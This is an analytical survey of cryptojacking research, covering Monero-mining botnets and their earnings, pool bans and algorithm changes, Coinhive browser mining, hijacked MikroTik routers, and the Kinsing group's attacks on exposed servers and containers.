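The two counts aren't independent. Palo Alto Networks gave Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil its malware collection, which supplied about half of their files, and nine of the ten richest wallets are the same in both lists. The counts' agreement on 4% to 5% of all coins mainly shows that two groups got similar results from the same pool records. It provides little evidence about wallets that neither group found.

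Unit 42 also checked the wallets' current hash rates, which totaled 19.5 MH/s, with 2.3 MH/s going to the fastest wallet. Unit 42 called this total about 2% of the network, which would fit the network's hash rate before the algorithm change of April 2018. But the check came after the change, and 19.5 MH/s is 4.2% of the 462 MH/s that Rüth and colleagues found for the network that spring. Unit 42's own income estimate supports the higher figure. At $220 per coin, $30,443 a day is 138 XMR, or about 4.3% of the coins issued daily.

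The hash rates of several wallets rose and fell once a day. Unit 42 suggested that the malware mined only at certain hours or when the user was away, or that the victims were in one region and switched off their computers in the evening. In each case, the thief had the full hash rate for only part of the day. Another wallet, which had earned about 2,000 XMR, had a much steadier hash rate, as a legitimate miner's wallet might.

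### Bans by mining pools

A large botnet is easy to notice at a mining pool because thousands of machines connect on behalf of one wallet. According to Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, more than about 100 machines on a wallet can raise suspicion. Forum users recommended staying below 2,000 machines to balance income against how long the botnet would last. Operators of bigger botnets could hide behind a proxy or join a private pool whose owner promised not to ban them.

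The 2,000-machine limit can't explain why most campaigns were so small. At 40 to 80 H/s per machine, 2,000 machines would have earned roughly 200 to 400 XMR a year in mid-2018. Nine campaigns in ten earned less than 100 XMR in total, so most thieves probably never had enough machines for the limit to matter.

Bans were mostly an inconvenience for large operators. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported the wallets they had found to the biggest pools in September 2018. Some pools refused to act, and minexmr, one of the most cooperative, banned only wallets with many connections, so a thief could avoid a ban by using a proxy. Most of the successful campaigns also used more than one pool already, so they could keep mining if one pool banned them. Smominru's operators had opened a new wallet after their ban.

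Two of the reported wallets belonged to the largest campaign, which Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil named Freebuf after one of its domains. Miners had connected to the pool from 5,352 internet addresses using one of these wallets and from 8,099 using the other. The pool banned both wallets in October 2018, and the operator moved to another pool. Freebuf's payments then fell almost to nothing, but Monero changed its algorithm the same month, so the ban may not have been the main cause. A second campaign, USA-138, suggests that it wasn't. The same pool banned its main wallet, but its operator switched pools and kept earning after the algorithm change.

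USA-138 also allows a rare estimate of how fast each machine mined. Miners using its main wallet had connected to the pool from more than 13,000 IP addresses since April 2018. The second-fastest wallet in Unit 42's check, at about 1.25 MH/s, is almost certainly the same one, because it begins with the same seven characters. That is up to 96 H/s per address, compared with 10.6 H/s per listed host for Smominru. The comparison is rough because the pool counted addresses instead of machines, over several months. Still, USA-138 had more than a fifth of Smominru's hash rate with a fortieth of its reported size.

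Pools still apply such limits. *Cryptominers' Anatomy* (Dahan, 2025) describes a pool rule that bans a wallet for an hour if more than 1,000 miners use that wallet. Dahan, a researcher at the internet company Akamai, used pool rules against two botnets. In the larger one, the victims' machines mined through a proxy at about 3.3 MH/s. He joined posing as another victim and sent false results until the pool banned the proxy, which stopped every machine behind it. The campaign's income fell from almost $50,000 a year to $12,000. The smaller botnet had no proxy, so Dahan triggered the limit on its wallet by opening thousands of connections, but mining recovered once he stopped.

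A proxy therefore protects an operator from bans based on the number of machines he runs, because it hides that number. But if the pool bans the proxy, all the machines behind it stop mining. The operator can set up a new proxy, but he then has to redirect every machine to it.

### Changes to the mining algorithm

Each time Monero changed its algorithm, thieves had to update the miner on every machine they controlled. A thief who had rented his infections might have to pay for them again. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil followed three changes, and their table gives the share of campaigns still active after each one:

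| Coins earned (XMR) | Campaigns | After April 2018 | After October 2018 | After March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 2,013 | 24.6% | 9.1% | 2.7% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 154 | 57.8% | 27.3% | 13.0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 53 | 49.1% | 18.9% | 5.7% |
| Over 10,000 | 15 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 13.3% |
| All | 2,235 | 27.6% | 10.7% | 3.5% |

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil write that about 72%, 89% and 96% of campaigns ceased at the three changes, but these figures are running totals. Of the campaigns still active after April 2018, about 61% had stopped by the October change, and about 67% of the rest had stopped after the March change. The April figure is the least informative because it includes every campaign that had ended for any reason since 2014.

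Many campaigns would have ended anyway, since about 63% lasted less than a year. At a steady rate matching that figure, about 41% of the campaigns running after the April change would have stopped by mid-October, and about 32% of the rest by the following March. The actual losses were one and a half to two times as high. The steady rate is a crude assumption, but it probably overstates normal losses, because the 63% includes campaigns cut short by the algorithm changes. The actual loss for March may also be overstated, because the data end in April 2019, when some operators may not have updated their miners yet.

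The end dates of the largest campaigns are stronger evidence. Five of the top ten stopped in April 2018 and a sixth in May, after running for between one and a half and more than three and a half years. So many long-running campaigns are unlikely to have stopped together by chance. Unit 42's figures support the dates, since the wallets behind several of these campaigns had the same totals in mid-2018 as in the later study. Three of the six had earned nearly all their coins years earlier, when the price was below $2, and by 2018 their operators probably no longer bothered to update the botnets.

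The algorithm change may not be the only reason campaigns stopped. Six of the campaigns that earned more than 10,000 XMR mined only at one pool, dwarfpool, and the records would look much the same if that pool had stopped serving Monero miners in April 2018. Monero's price was also falling that year. A thief pays nothing for the electricity, so a low price is no reason to switch off a working botnet, but it makes a broken one less worth repairing.

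The changes stopped many campaigns, particularly those whose operators had lost interest or couldn't reach the infected machines. They didn't necessarily help the victims, since Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil saw many outdated miners still running.

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil suggested that Monero should change its algorithm more often, and in ways designed to hinder botnets. Instead, Monero adopted RandomX in November 2019 and kept it, so botnet operators went years without another forced change.

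### What has changed since 2019

Nobody seems to have repeated the count across all campaigns. More recent sources report the number of attacks or follow single operators. Akamai's *Cryptominers' Anatomy* reports a huge rise in malicious mining in 2023 that continued in 2024. The rise doesn't show how much computing power the thieves obtained, because a thousand attacks on small machines may yield less than one on a large server. Akamai also found that the typical miner still behaved much as it had ten years earlier.

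Akamai found one operator, active since at least June 2018, who earned an average of about 300 XMR a year. The operator must have got through the algorithm changes of October 2018 and March 2019 and the later move to RandomX. At today's rate of 432 XMR a day, 300 XMR is about 0.19% of a year's new coins. The fastest wallet in Unit 42's check had about 0.5% of the network's hash rate.

Other recent earnings look even smaller. Elastic's *Fake Installers to Monero* follows an operation that has spread miners through fake software installers since late 2023. The operation's four known wallets had received 27.88 XMR, which falls in Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's lowest bracket. But mining a coin now takes about eleven times as much laptop time as it did in the spring of 2018, so 27.88 XMR represents as much laptop time as roughly 300 XMR did then. The margin of error is wide because the mining difficulty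 varied over the operation's life.

These examples can't show whether campaigns as large as Freebuf still exist. Proxies keep the wallet address out of the malware, so the method that worked in 2019 would now miss any large operator who consistently uses a proxy. Some thieves now also mine other currencies. Akamai found malware that mines Zephyr, a smaller currency that uses the same RandomX algorithm as Monero, and a search of Monero pools would miss those earnings.

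## Coinhive and mining in web browsers

The campaigns that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil counted all depended on installed malware. In September 2017 a German company, Coinhive, released a script that let any website owner mine Monero in visitors' browsers. Coinhive operated for eighteen months, and in mid-2018 its users together mined about as fast as the Smominru botnet had that January, although a typical visitor mined for only a few minutes.

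### How a page mined

A website owner who registered with Coinhive received an identifier called a site key and pasted a few lines of code into the page. When a visitor opened the page, the browser downloaded Coinhive's script, which usually started one background thread for each processor core and connected to Coinhive's mining pool. The pool sent a job, and the threads began hashing in WebAssembly, a code format introduced in 2017 that browsers execute much faster than ordinary page scripts. Coinhive credited the submitted hashes to the site key, paid the key's holder 70% of the mined coins and kept 30%.

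The script installed nothing, so once the visitor closed the tab it could use the same computer again only if the visitor came back.

Site owners could throttle the script to make it less noticeable. Coinhive's own example left 30% of the processor idle, and Musch and colleagues found that mining pages most often used between 50% and 70%. About 5% of the sites tried to use more cores than the computer had. Even when Musch and colleagues set the script to use 1% of the processor, it used at least 20%, because it never paused for more than two seconds between hashes.

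### Mining with and without consent

Coinhive presented its mining script as an alternative to advertising, and some site owners used it that way. The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, added the script within days of Coinhive's launch without asking visitors, and later put a notice at the bottom of its homepage. Other site owners did not know the script was running on their pages. *Inadvertently Making Cyber Criminals Rich* (Bijmans, Booij and Doerr, 2019) mentions scripts planted on Indian government pages and on the website of the American broadcaster Showtime.

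The visitor's computer does the same work no matter who added the mining script, and researchers usually can't tell from the script who did. Musch and colleagues therefore counted every page that started mining automatically, even if it displayed a notice. They reasoned that visitors who learn about the mining after it has begun haven't agreed to it.

When ad blockers began to block its script, Coinhive released a second version, AuthedMine, which mined only with the visitor's permission. Few sites adopted it. Bijmans and colleagues visited about 1.77 million websites around New Year 2019 and found AuthedMine on 227 of them, compared with 10,100 sites that mined without asking. JSEcoin, another service that asked first, was on 2,477 sites. Neither AuthedMine nor JSEcoin mined during the crawl, because the crawler never gave permission.

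There is a little evidence on how visitors respond when a site asks permission to mine. In *On legitimate mining of cryptocurrency in the browser*, Venskutonis, Collison and Hao (2018) made 107 volunteers choose between advertisements and mining before they could read a blog. Only 23 chose mining. Among those who chose advertisements, the most common reason was concern about their device's performance. The miners' median session was six times as long as the other group's, but people who opt for an unfamiliar technology may be more interested in a blog about it.

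Coinhive also let people create short links that opened only after the visitor's browser had computed a set number of hashes. Visitors saw a progress bar while they waited. Rüth and colleagues found 1.7 million of these links in February 2018, and ten users had created about 85% of them. Most took less than 51 seconds to open on a 2013 laptop, but hundreds required 10^19 hashes, which would have taken the laptop billions of years. Their creators had probably misunderstood the setting.

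### Counting the sites

Rüth and colleagues made the broadest search. They downloaded the start of the front page of some 138 million domains and searched it for patterns from NoCoin, a public blocklist of mining scripts. Matches were most common among the million most popular sites, but even there only about 0.07% matched. Because pattern matching was unreliable, they also loaded the popular sites and all the .org sites in a real browser and examined the WebAssembly code that ran. In the top million they found mining code on 737 sites, of which NoCoin had recognised 129. Another 864 sites matched the blocklist but ran no mining code, some because they used a gaming advertisement network that the list had wrongly included.

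Musch and colleagues looked for processor load instead. They loaded each of the top million sites in a browser that reported having four cores, and picked out 4,627 sites that kept the processor busy or used technologies typical of miners. They then left each of these pages untouched for 30 seconds. If a single function still used at least 10% of the processor, they counted the page as an active miner. They found 1,939, about one site in 500. Another 567 sites contained the same code but weren't mining during the visit. On some of these the miner was broken, and on others it started only after a click.

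| Crawl | Sites visited | Actively mining | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rüth and colleagues, May 2018 | Top million | 737 | 0.07% |
| Musch and colleagues, May 2018 | Top million | 1,939 | 0.19% |
| Bijmans and colleagues, New Year 2019 | Top million | 648 | 0.065% |
| Bijmans and colleagues, January to April 2019 | 48.9 million chosen at random | 5,190 | 0.011% |

The first two rows cover the same list of sites in the same month but differ by a factor of 2.6. Musch and colleagues found WebAssembly code of any kind on 2,477 sites, while Rüth and colleagues found it on only 796. The gap therefore comes mostly from how the two crawlers loaded pages, not from how the researchers identified miners. The higher count is probably more accurate, since a crawler is more likely to miss a script than to record one that isn't there. Both crawls missed sites that mined only on inner pages.

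The last row is the best estimate for the web as a whole, where mining was much rarer than on popular sites. The share is probably a little too low for Coinhive's busiest period, because Coinhive stopped mining on 8 March 2019 and the crawl ran until 3 April.

Most sites didn't mine for long. Bijmans and colleagues revisited 1,725 sites ten months after other researchers had listed them as miners in March 2018. They found that 85% no longer mined and only 7% still used the same site key.

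### Organised campaigns

A site key identifies the account that gets paid, so the same key on many unrelated sites suggests that one person planted it on all of them. Bijmans and colleagues defined a campaign as more than five sites that shared a key, a server or some other distinctive feature. They found 204 campaigns, which covered 5,733 of the 10,100 mining sites.

The largest campaigns spread through software that many websites share. One covered 987 sites that ran WordPress, a popular program for managing websites, and had the same malicious file in their plug-ins and themes. Another used known flaws in Drupal, a similar program, to reach 317 sites. The researchers first found a third campaign on 68 sites, but when they searched a database of web pages for its keys, they found 855, including the website of Belarus's education ministry. The campaign's script stopped mining whenever someone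 opened the browser's tools for inspecting a page.

Musch and colleagues traced a cluster of 315 sites to a company that offered free website hosting. A banner advertising the company's services delivered the mining script, which ran only on the first page a visitor opened in any twelve-hour period. The owners of these sites may well have been unaware of the script.

It is harder to establish how many site owners mined on purpose. Bijmans and colleagues found that 78% of site keys appeared on only one site, and took this as a sign that many owners had installed the script themselves. But one Coinhive account could hold many keys, so an attacker could have used a different key for each hacked site.

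### What one site earned

The most profitable site that Musch and colleagues found was cinecalidad.to. It had about 1.3 million visits a day, and the average visit lasted 4 minutes 10 seconds. They assumed a visitor's computer computed 80 hashes per second. At the time, Coinhive paid 0.00005749 XMR per million hashes, and one XMR was worth $225.

- 1.3 million visits × 250 seconds = 325 million seconds, or about 90,000 hours a day
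- 325 million seconds × 80 H/s = 26 billion hashes
- 26,000 million hashes × 0.00005749 XMR per million = 1.49 XMR, or about $336 a day

The 90,000 hours are equivalent to about 3,760 computers running around the clock, so it took nearly 350 daily visits to match one permanently hijacked machine of the same speed. Most mining sites were far smaller. Each day, the average site had about 25,000 visits of roughly three minutes each, matched the output of 65 computers, and earned $5.80.

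The 80 H/s figure is the weakest part of the estimate. Musch and colleagues measured between 35 and 149 H/s on four Intel processors, but only 12 and 35 H/s on two phone chips. Throttling would lower the average further. At 25 H/s, the rate Bijmans later used for a mix of computers and phones, cinecalidad.to would have earned about $105 a day.

Advertising paid much better. Venskutonis and colleagues put mining revenue at 46 times less than advertising revenue for the same visitors. Their volunteers' devices averaged 63.7 H/s in sessions of about two and a half minutes, which earned roughly a hundredth of a cent per session. The advertisements would have earned about half a cent. (The 46 comes from dividing two rounded totals. They also calculated that mining would match advertising at 2,739 H/s, which is 43 times the measured rate.)

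They estimated advertising income rather than measuring it, assuming $2.80 per thousand advertisements, less Google's fee, and about two and a half advertisements per session. At those rates, cinecalidad.to could have earned around $6,200 a day from advertising, 18 times its mining income. Musch and colleagues used a lower rate of $1 per thousand visits, which would give $1,300 a day, or about four times the mining income. Bijmans and colleagues cite a larger study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, who found that advertising paid more than five times as much as mining unless visitors stayed for over 5.3 minutes. The ratio depends on the site, but mining earned less in every comparison. Musch and colleagues estimated that even Pornhub, with 81 million visitors a day who stayed for ten minutes, would earn $50,000 a day from mining and $81,000 from advertising.

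This explains why few honest site owners would choose mining. It matters less to a thief, who gives up no advertising income by planting a script on somebody else's site.

### Thirty million short visits a day

Estimates from visitor numbers depend on an assumed hash rate, but Rüth and colleagues measured Coinhive's output directly. Every job a pool sends out contains a fingerprint of the transactions in the proposed block, including the payment to the pool. They connected to all 32 of Coinhive's servers and asked for a new job every half second. When a new block appeared in Monero's public chain, they checked whether its fingerprint matched one of those jobs, which would mean that Coinhive's users had found the block.

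This method attributed 1.18% of blocks to Coinhive in the spring of 2018, which corresponds to 5.5 MH/s. Both figures are minimums, because the method can miss some of Coinhive's blocks but can't wrongly credit it with others. Coinhive's users mined 1,231 XMR in May 2018, 1,293 in June and 1,215 in July, which suggests that the service held steady. Coinhive had claimed a peak of 13.5 MH/s in its first weeks, but a momentary peak isn't comparable with an average over a month.

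The visitor-based estimates look too high compared with Coinhive's 5.5 MH/s. If each of the 1,939 sites that Musch and colleagues found had been equivalent to 65 computers mining at 80 H/s each, together they would have produced 10 MH/s. Some of those sites used services other than Coinhive, but Coinhive's figure also included its short links and sites outside the top million. Throttling and slow phones could easily account for the difference.

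At 5.5 MH/s, Coinhive's users computed about 475 billion hashes a day. A three-minute visit at 80 H/s contributes 14,400 hashes, so the total represents about 33 million visits. Bijmans and colleagues estimated 32 million connections a day to Coinhive's servers in mid-2018, using a sample of the connections that crossed one large operator's network. The close match must be partly luck, because the operator saw only some of the world's traffic, one visit could open several connections, and the number of visits would be higher if the computers ran slower than 80 H/s.

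Together, those visits provided as much computing as 69,000 computers running continuously at 80 H/s. Mining can use short visits with hardly any loss. Under the target that Musch and colleagues describe, a browser running at 80 H/s submitted a result about every three seconds, and Coinhive credited it immediately, so even a ten-second visit earned something for the holder of the site key. A job that needed ten uninterrupted minutes on one machine would have failed on most of these visits, even though the total computing time was the same.

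Hacking more websites wouldn't have made visits longer, either. Twice as many sites would have given a thief twice as many visitors at once, but each would still have left after a few minutes.

### Scripts inserted by hijacked routers

Starting in July 2018, thieves hijacked MikroTik routers, which both homes and internet providers use, to mine cryptocurrency in the browser of anyone who visited an unencrypted page through them. They exploited a security flaw that MikroTik had fixed in April, but many owners hadn't installed the update. A hijacked router intercepted requests for web pages and returned a page containing a mining script, with the requested site displayed inside it. The thieves didn't have to break into the websites or the visitors' computers.

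For his master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Inadvertently Making Cybercriminals Rich*, Bijmans (2019) tracked these routers until April 2019. He used twice-weekly scans of the whole internet, which could detect the hijacked routers because they also showed their mining page to outsiders. He counted 1,452,550 infected addresses in total, or about 70% of all the MikroTik routers thought to be in use. At the peak, on 19 December 2018, 460,618 were infected at once. The peak figure is more reliable, because changing addresses can inflate a ten-month total. Bijmans, Booij and Doerr published the router study later that year as *Just the Tip of the Iceberg*.

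Half of the infections ended within 18 days, while 30% lasted more than 50 days, so the thieves had to keep adding routers to maintain their numbers. They also took routers from each other. Bijmans found 140 site keys, and 55% of the routers carried more than one over time. Some of these changes were probably one operator switching between their own keys, since he linked about 40 keys to a single actor by their identical settings and similar growth.

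Near the end of January 2019, the number of infected routers dropped from 440,254 to 67,934 within three days. Bijmans looked for evidence of a coordinated clean-up and found none.

The number of infected routers doesn't measure how much the thieves mined, because users' browsers did the hashing. Kenin, a researcher at the security company Trustwave, told SecurityWeek that each router served at least tens of users a day and perhaps hundreds. According to Trend Micro's *Over 200,000 MikroTik Routers Compromised in Cryptojacking Campaign*, the thieves noticed that the extra load and traffic had attracted attention, and began to insert the script only into error pages. A router could then still count as infected while contributing very little mining.

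Bijmans estimated that the ten most profitable site keys earned more than $1 million a month between August and December 2018. This is very hard to believe, because at his average price of $92.20 it would be about 11,300 XMR a month. That is nine times what all of Coinhive's users had mined in a month that summer and around an eighth of all the Monero issued each month. At least four of the ten keys belonged to Coinhive accounts and made up half of the estimate, yet connections to Coinhive's servers declined after the summer in the traffic data.

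The error probably comes from how he counted visits. He counted every unencrypted web connection through an infected router as six seconds of mining, which he considered very cautious because visits to popular sites last almost five minutes on average. But a browser may open dozens of connections to load one page, and other devices open them when nobody is looking at a page.

A rough calculation gives a more modest result. Suppose each of the 460,618 routers served ten people, who each spent ten minutes a day on unencrypted pages, and their devices ran at 25 H/s. Together, those devices would have matched 32,000 of the same devices mining full time, or 0.8 MH/s. With a hundred people per router, the total would be 8 MH/s, more than Coinhive's in mid-2018. Nobody has measured the real number of users or their time on such pages, so the range can't be narrowed much.

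In December 2018 the servers of CoinImp, a rival that charged no fee, handled more than twice as much traffic as Coinhive's, yet Bijmans and colleagues found Coinhive on about three quarters of mining websites and CoinImp on about 3%. The hijacked routers might explain part of this mismatch. Many of them had switched to CoinImp that autumn, and a crawler that visits websites can't detect scripts that somebody else's router inserts. The routers can't explain all of it, because CoinImp had overtaken Coinhive in April, three months before the first mining routers appeared.

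### The closure of Coinhive

On 26 February 2019 Coinhive announced that it would stop mining on 8 March because the service was no longer "economically viable". The Hacker News (2019) quotes Coinhive's reasons: its hash rate had fallen by more than half after Monero's last algorithm change, Monero's price had dropped by over 85% in a year, and another algorithm change was due on 9 March. Krebs on Security (2019) gives Monero's price as $342 in March 2018 and less than $50 at the time of the announcement.

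In mid-2018, Coinhive's users mined about $150,000 worth of Monero a month, of which Coinhive kept $45,000. Monero's total hash rate later rose to about 1.3 GH/s, according to CryptoGlobe, and the block reward shrank to roughly 3.3 XMR. At half their earlier 5.5 MH/s, or 2.75 MH/s, Coinhive's users would then have mined about 150 XMR a month, worth no more than $7,500. Coinhive's share would have been about $2,200, hardly enough to pay for a few dozen servers and the people to run them.

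The timing was unlucky, because any miner who maintained the same speed earned about six times as much after the March change. To benefit, Coinhive would have needed to adapt its script to the new algorithm, and even then it would have earned only about a third of its mid-2018 income.

Coinhive must have lost some visitors to blocking, though blocking isn't among the reasons in the quoted statement. By 2018 the browser Opera had built the NoCoin list into its ad blocker, and two Chrome extensions for blocking miners together had about 730,000 users. Antivirus software probably reached more people. The antivirus company Avast told BetaNews that it had blocked all mining by default since 2018. Nobody seems to have measured how much this reduced Coinhive's hash rate.

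The blocklists worked much better against Coinhive than against its imitators. They matched the address of its script but often missed copies on other servers or under other names. Musch and colleagues tested three lists against their 2,506 sites. The best list detected 56% of them, and the other two detected just over 40%. They proposed that browsers give each tab a quota of processor time, and slow the tab down or warn the user when the quota runs out. This would work on any miner, however well its code was disguised, but it could also interrupt legitimate pages that need a lot of computing.

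Some thieves had left Coinhive before it closed. Troy Mursch, a security researcher who tracked cryptojacking, told Krebs on Security that most of them had moved to pools with much lower fees. Bijmans and colleagues continued until 5 May 2019 to visit the mining sites they had found. When Coinhive shut down, the number of active miners collapsed, and few sites replaced the script. Installations of CoinImp and another rival, Cryptoloot, increased slightly, but only when the dead scripts began to produce errors.

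Bijmans and colleagues take this as confirmation that much of the mining wasn't the owners' doing, since an owner who relied on the income would have found another service. The evidence suggests this, but an owner making a few cents a day might not have bothered to switch either. Because thieves depended on one company, thousands of their planted scripts became useless on the same day, and each hacked site needed a new script before it could mine again.

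Monero's move to RandomX in November 2019 made mining it in a web page impractical, so a thief who wanted Monero had to install software on the victim's machine. Scripts in web pages could still mine other currencies. Musch and colleagues extracted 36 wallets in 2018, and eight of them were for currencies other than Monero.

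## Kinsing on exposed servers and containers

Servers are the best targets for thieves who install their miners. Kinsing is both a group that hijacks Linux servers and the malware it uses. The group emerged in 2019 and has been one of the most active in cryptojacking since. There seems to be no sound public figure for its total hash rate. There is better evidence on how an infection unfolds and on how rival thieves fight over the same servers, a fight that makes their botnets look larger than they are.

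The security company Aqua Security named the malware Kinsing in 2020. Other researchers call the group behind it H2Miner or Resourceful Wolf. The group is still active. In *Cryptomining group Kinsing expands operations to Russia, researchers warn*, Antoniuk reports a wave of attacks on Russian companies that began in April 2025. That July, in *Old Miner, New Tricks*, Pradhan (2025) described rented servers that held updated versions of the group's malware alongside ransomware and password stealers. MalwareBazaar, a public collection of malware samples, lists a Kinsing file first seen on 18 February 2026.

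### Why servers

Mining malware had long infected home and office computers, but Kinsing seems to have attacked servers from the start. According to Aqua Security's *Aqua Nautilus Reveals Millions of Potential Kinsing Attacks Daily* (2024), Kinsing's first targets were badly configured cloud systems.

A server runs day and night, usually has more processor cores than a laptop, and has nobody sitting in front of it. If it is in a cloud provider's data centre, its owner doesn't notice the heat or the fan noise. Dahan checked which organisations' machines were contacting public mining pools and found that universities were among the most affected, presumably because they have a lot of computing power that nobody watches closely.

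Companies also lose track of cloud servers. Fuentes, Hilt and colleagues explain in *A Floating Battleground*, a study of cloud mining groups for the security company Trend Micro, that staff can rent a server quickly and often leave it online after the job is done, with nobody updating its software. Few of these servers run the security products standard on office computers, so thieves seldom have to change their tools. Most of the servers have no graphics card, which makes Monero the obvious currency to mine.

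### Exposed management interfaces

Many servers run programs in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs and isolate it from others on the same machine. Tools such as Docker and Kubernetes start and manage containers, and administrators can control these tools over a network. If an administrator leaves Docker's control interface open to the internet without a password, anyone can start a container on the server with a miner in it. Docker often has full control of the server, so an intruder can often take over the rest of the machine too. Docker doesn't open this interface by default, so someone must have opened it, perhaps by accident.

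Kinsing first attracted attention by searching for such interfaces. FXStreet (2020) quotes Aqua Security's warning of "thousands of attempts taking place nearly on a daily basis", more than the company had seen in some time.

The botnet may have been smaller than that suggests, because there may not have been many machines to take. In *Container Orchestration Honeypot*, Spahn, Hanke and colleagues (2023) searched the internet for exposed container software. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, listed 707,134 hosts running the relevant products. When the researchers contacted candidate hosts directly, only about 20,000 were open, and only 580 of those ran Docker. Most of the others ran Kubernetes, and many of these exposed a read-only interface, which leaks information but doesn't let a stranger start a miner. The paper also cites an earlier scan that found more than 380,000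 Kubernetes control servers without access controls, but the researchers' own check confirmed only 612.

The search covered only the standard network ports, and there may have been more open Docker servers in 2020. But if the number was anywhere near 580, thousands of attempts a day must have hit the same machines repeatedly.

Spahn and colleagues also set up a honeypot, a machine that researchers leave open on purpose to record attacks. The first attackers arrived within minutes. Thieves evidently find open servers easily, so the number of such servers and the competition for them are more likely to limit theft.

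### From published flaw to running miner

Kinsing also exploits flaws in ordinary server software, and Aqua Security has identified more than 75 applications that it attacks. A newly published flaw gives thieves more servers to attack, but the number falls as owners install the fix, so thieves who act quickly can reach more of them. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to keep logs. Fuentes and colleagues write that Kinsing was exploiting it within two days.

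Four years later, thieves took about as long to exploit React2Shell, a flaw in widely used software for building websites. The flaw became public on 3 December 2025, and a fix was available the same day. *React2Shell Reflections* (Jones, 2026) reports that within 30 hours of the fix, somebody had published code that could exploit any unfixed server. Microsoft detected attacks from 5 December. Most of the successful ones came from security testers, but the real attackers mainly installed coin miners. The accounts cited here don't name Kinsing.

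JPCERT/CC's *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026) describes attacks on one server. JPCERT/CC, which coordinates responses to computer attacks in Japan, dates the first miner to the afternoon of 5 December. Intruders installed another miner the next morning and a third on 7 December. Between these installations, they added several programs for controlling the server remotely. More than 100 internet addresses sent requests that looked like attempts to use the React2Shell flaw. The owner found out on the evening of 7 December, when a user reported that someone had replaced the website with a warning to fix the flaw. By then the first miner had been on the server for up to 54 hours.

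Old flaws also still work. In the Russian attacks of 2025, Kinsing tried one that the software's developers had fixed in 2017. The owner of a server that has gone eight years without an update probably won't notice a miner soon, although many other thieves will have had time to find the server too.

Thieves also attack new kinds of target without changing much else. In June 2026, Trend Micro described a different mining campaign that broke into servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The attackers used an existing set of mining tools and changed only how they got in.

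### The first ten minutes

The newest detailed account of a Kinsing infection comes from Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025), in *An Orchestrated Sandbox for Side-Channel Analysis of Cyber-Physical Systems Malware*, which they revised in 2026. They ran one sample on a simulated computer of about the power of a Raspberry Pi, with a live internet connection, and stopped it after ten minutes. Their recording shows this sequence:

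| Time into the run | What happened |
|---|---|
| 100 to 120 seconds | The malware downloaded its main program and a tool that hides it |
| 260 to 270 seconds | It fetched further files from other servers |
| 270 seconds | It downloaded the miner, disguised as a harmless program, and started mining |
| 430 seconds | It downloaded a script that removes competing malware and keeps Kinsing installed, and a program that looks for other machines to infect |

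Mining therefore started less than five minutes into the run and more than two and a half minutes before the script for removing rivals arrived. This is only one sample on one small machine, and Kinsing may work in a different order on a large server.

Udeshi and colleagues then repeated the run without the internet, using a system that supplied saved copies of the files the malware had requested in the first run. The malware fetched the miner as before, but the miner never started because the saved files couldn't reproduce the malware's exchanges with its operators' servers. The malware then tried to reach other servers, including some through the anonymity network Tor, and contacted 59 addresses that hadn't appeared in the first run. A server can therefore have the miner on its disk without mining for the thief. Similarly, one server infected by Smominru didn't begin mining until 82 days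 later.

Once installed, the malware is hard to remove because it creates scheduled tasks that reinstall it if the owner deletes the files. BeInCrypto's *A New Malware Is Hijacking Computers to Secretly Mine Monero (XMR)* describes a 2025 version that downloaded itself again every ten minutes on Linux, so the miner may soon return if the owner stops it but misses the task.

### Several thieves on one processor

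A processor can compute only so many hashes a second. If two mining programs run at full load on the same server, the operating system gives each roughly half of the processor's time. A thief who removes the other program can therefore roughly double his income from that server without infecting anything new.

Aqua Security reported in 2023 that Kinsing stops and uninstalls other programs that use a lot of processing power. Most of its rivals do the same. Fuentes and colleagues compare the scripts that do this to primitive antivirus software, since they work through a list of known competitors. A group that renames its files escapes until its rivals update their lists. Kinsing went further by using random file names, copying itself to several places and deleting its setup files, which made it hard for owners and rivals to find.

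Kinsing's main rival, a group called 8220, attacks much of the same software. The two sometimes removed each other from the same server several times in a day. After Kinsing had become better at hiding, Fuentes and colleagues watched a server that it already held. 8220 broke in seven times within a few days, and Kinsing removed it each time. 8220 never stayed longer than 13 minutes, so it held the server for at most 91 minutes in total, or about 2% of the time if "a few days" means three.

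Some attackers also close the security hole they used to get in, as Smominru's operators did. Kinsing evidently hadn't closed every hole on this server, since 8220 kept getting back in. The first intruder on JPCERT/CC's server apparently hadn't either, judging by how many others followed.

Some groups don't fight the others. Outlaw mostly guesses passwords instead of exploiting flaws, so it rarely encounters them. Kek Security attacks some of the same servers as Kinsing and 8220 but seldom removes their miners. TeamTNT, which also steals login details for its victims' cloud accounts, may have begun by looking for servers that Kinsing had already infected.

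Competition also depends on cryptocurrency prices. Infosecurity Magazine's *Kiss-a-Dog Cryptojacking Campaign Targets Docker and Kubernetes* relays a report by the security company CrowdStrike that several groups cut back after prices crashed in mid-2022. New campaigns started that October, and CrowdStrike thought they were taking advantage of the lack of competition.

Adding up the nominal sizes of different botnets is therefore a mistake. Suppose researchers count 50,000 servers for Kinsing and 30,000 for 8220, and 20,000 of them are on both lists. The two groups then have 60,000 servers between them, not 80,000. If 8220 holds the shared servers only 2% of the time, as on the server above, its 30,000 servers give it about as much computing power as 10,400 held full-time. These figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real overlap. Groups that use the same flaws in the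 same weeks probably share many servers, while Kinsing and Outlaw probably share few.

Earnings from different groups can be added without double counting, even if the groups took turns on the same machines, because a processor computes each hash for one miner and the pool credits it to one wallet. This is another reason to trust totals like Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's more than a sum of botnet sizes.

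Thieves who don't make most of their money from mining also use some of a compromised server's time. Fuentes and colleagues describe intruders who break into servers to sell access to them and run a miner while they wait for a buyer. The buyer is typically an extortionist or a data thief, and the mining is likely to end once he encrypts the server or the owner discovers the theft.

### One server's processor and bill

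To find out how a miner affects its victim, Fuentes and colleagues installed XMRig, the mining program that most of these groups use, on one of their own cloud servers. The server was already running a web service that used about 13% of the processor on average. The miner raised processor use to 100%, and the web service became very slow and at times unusable.

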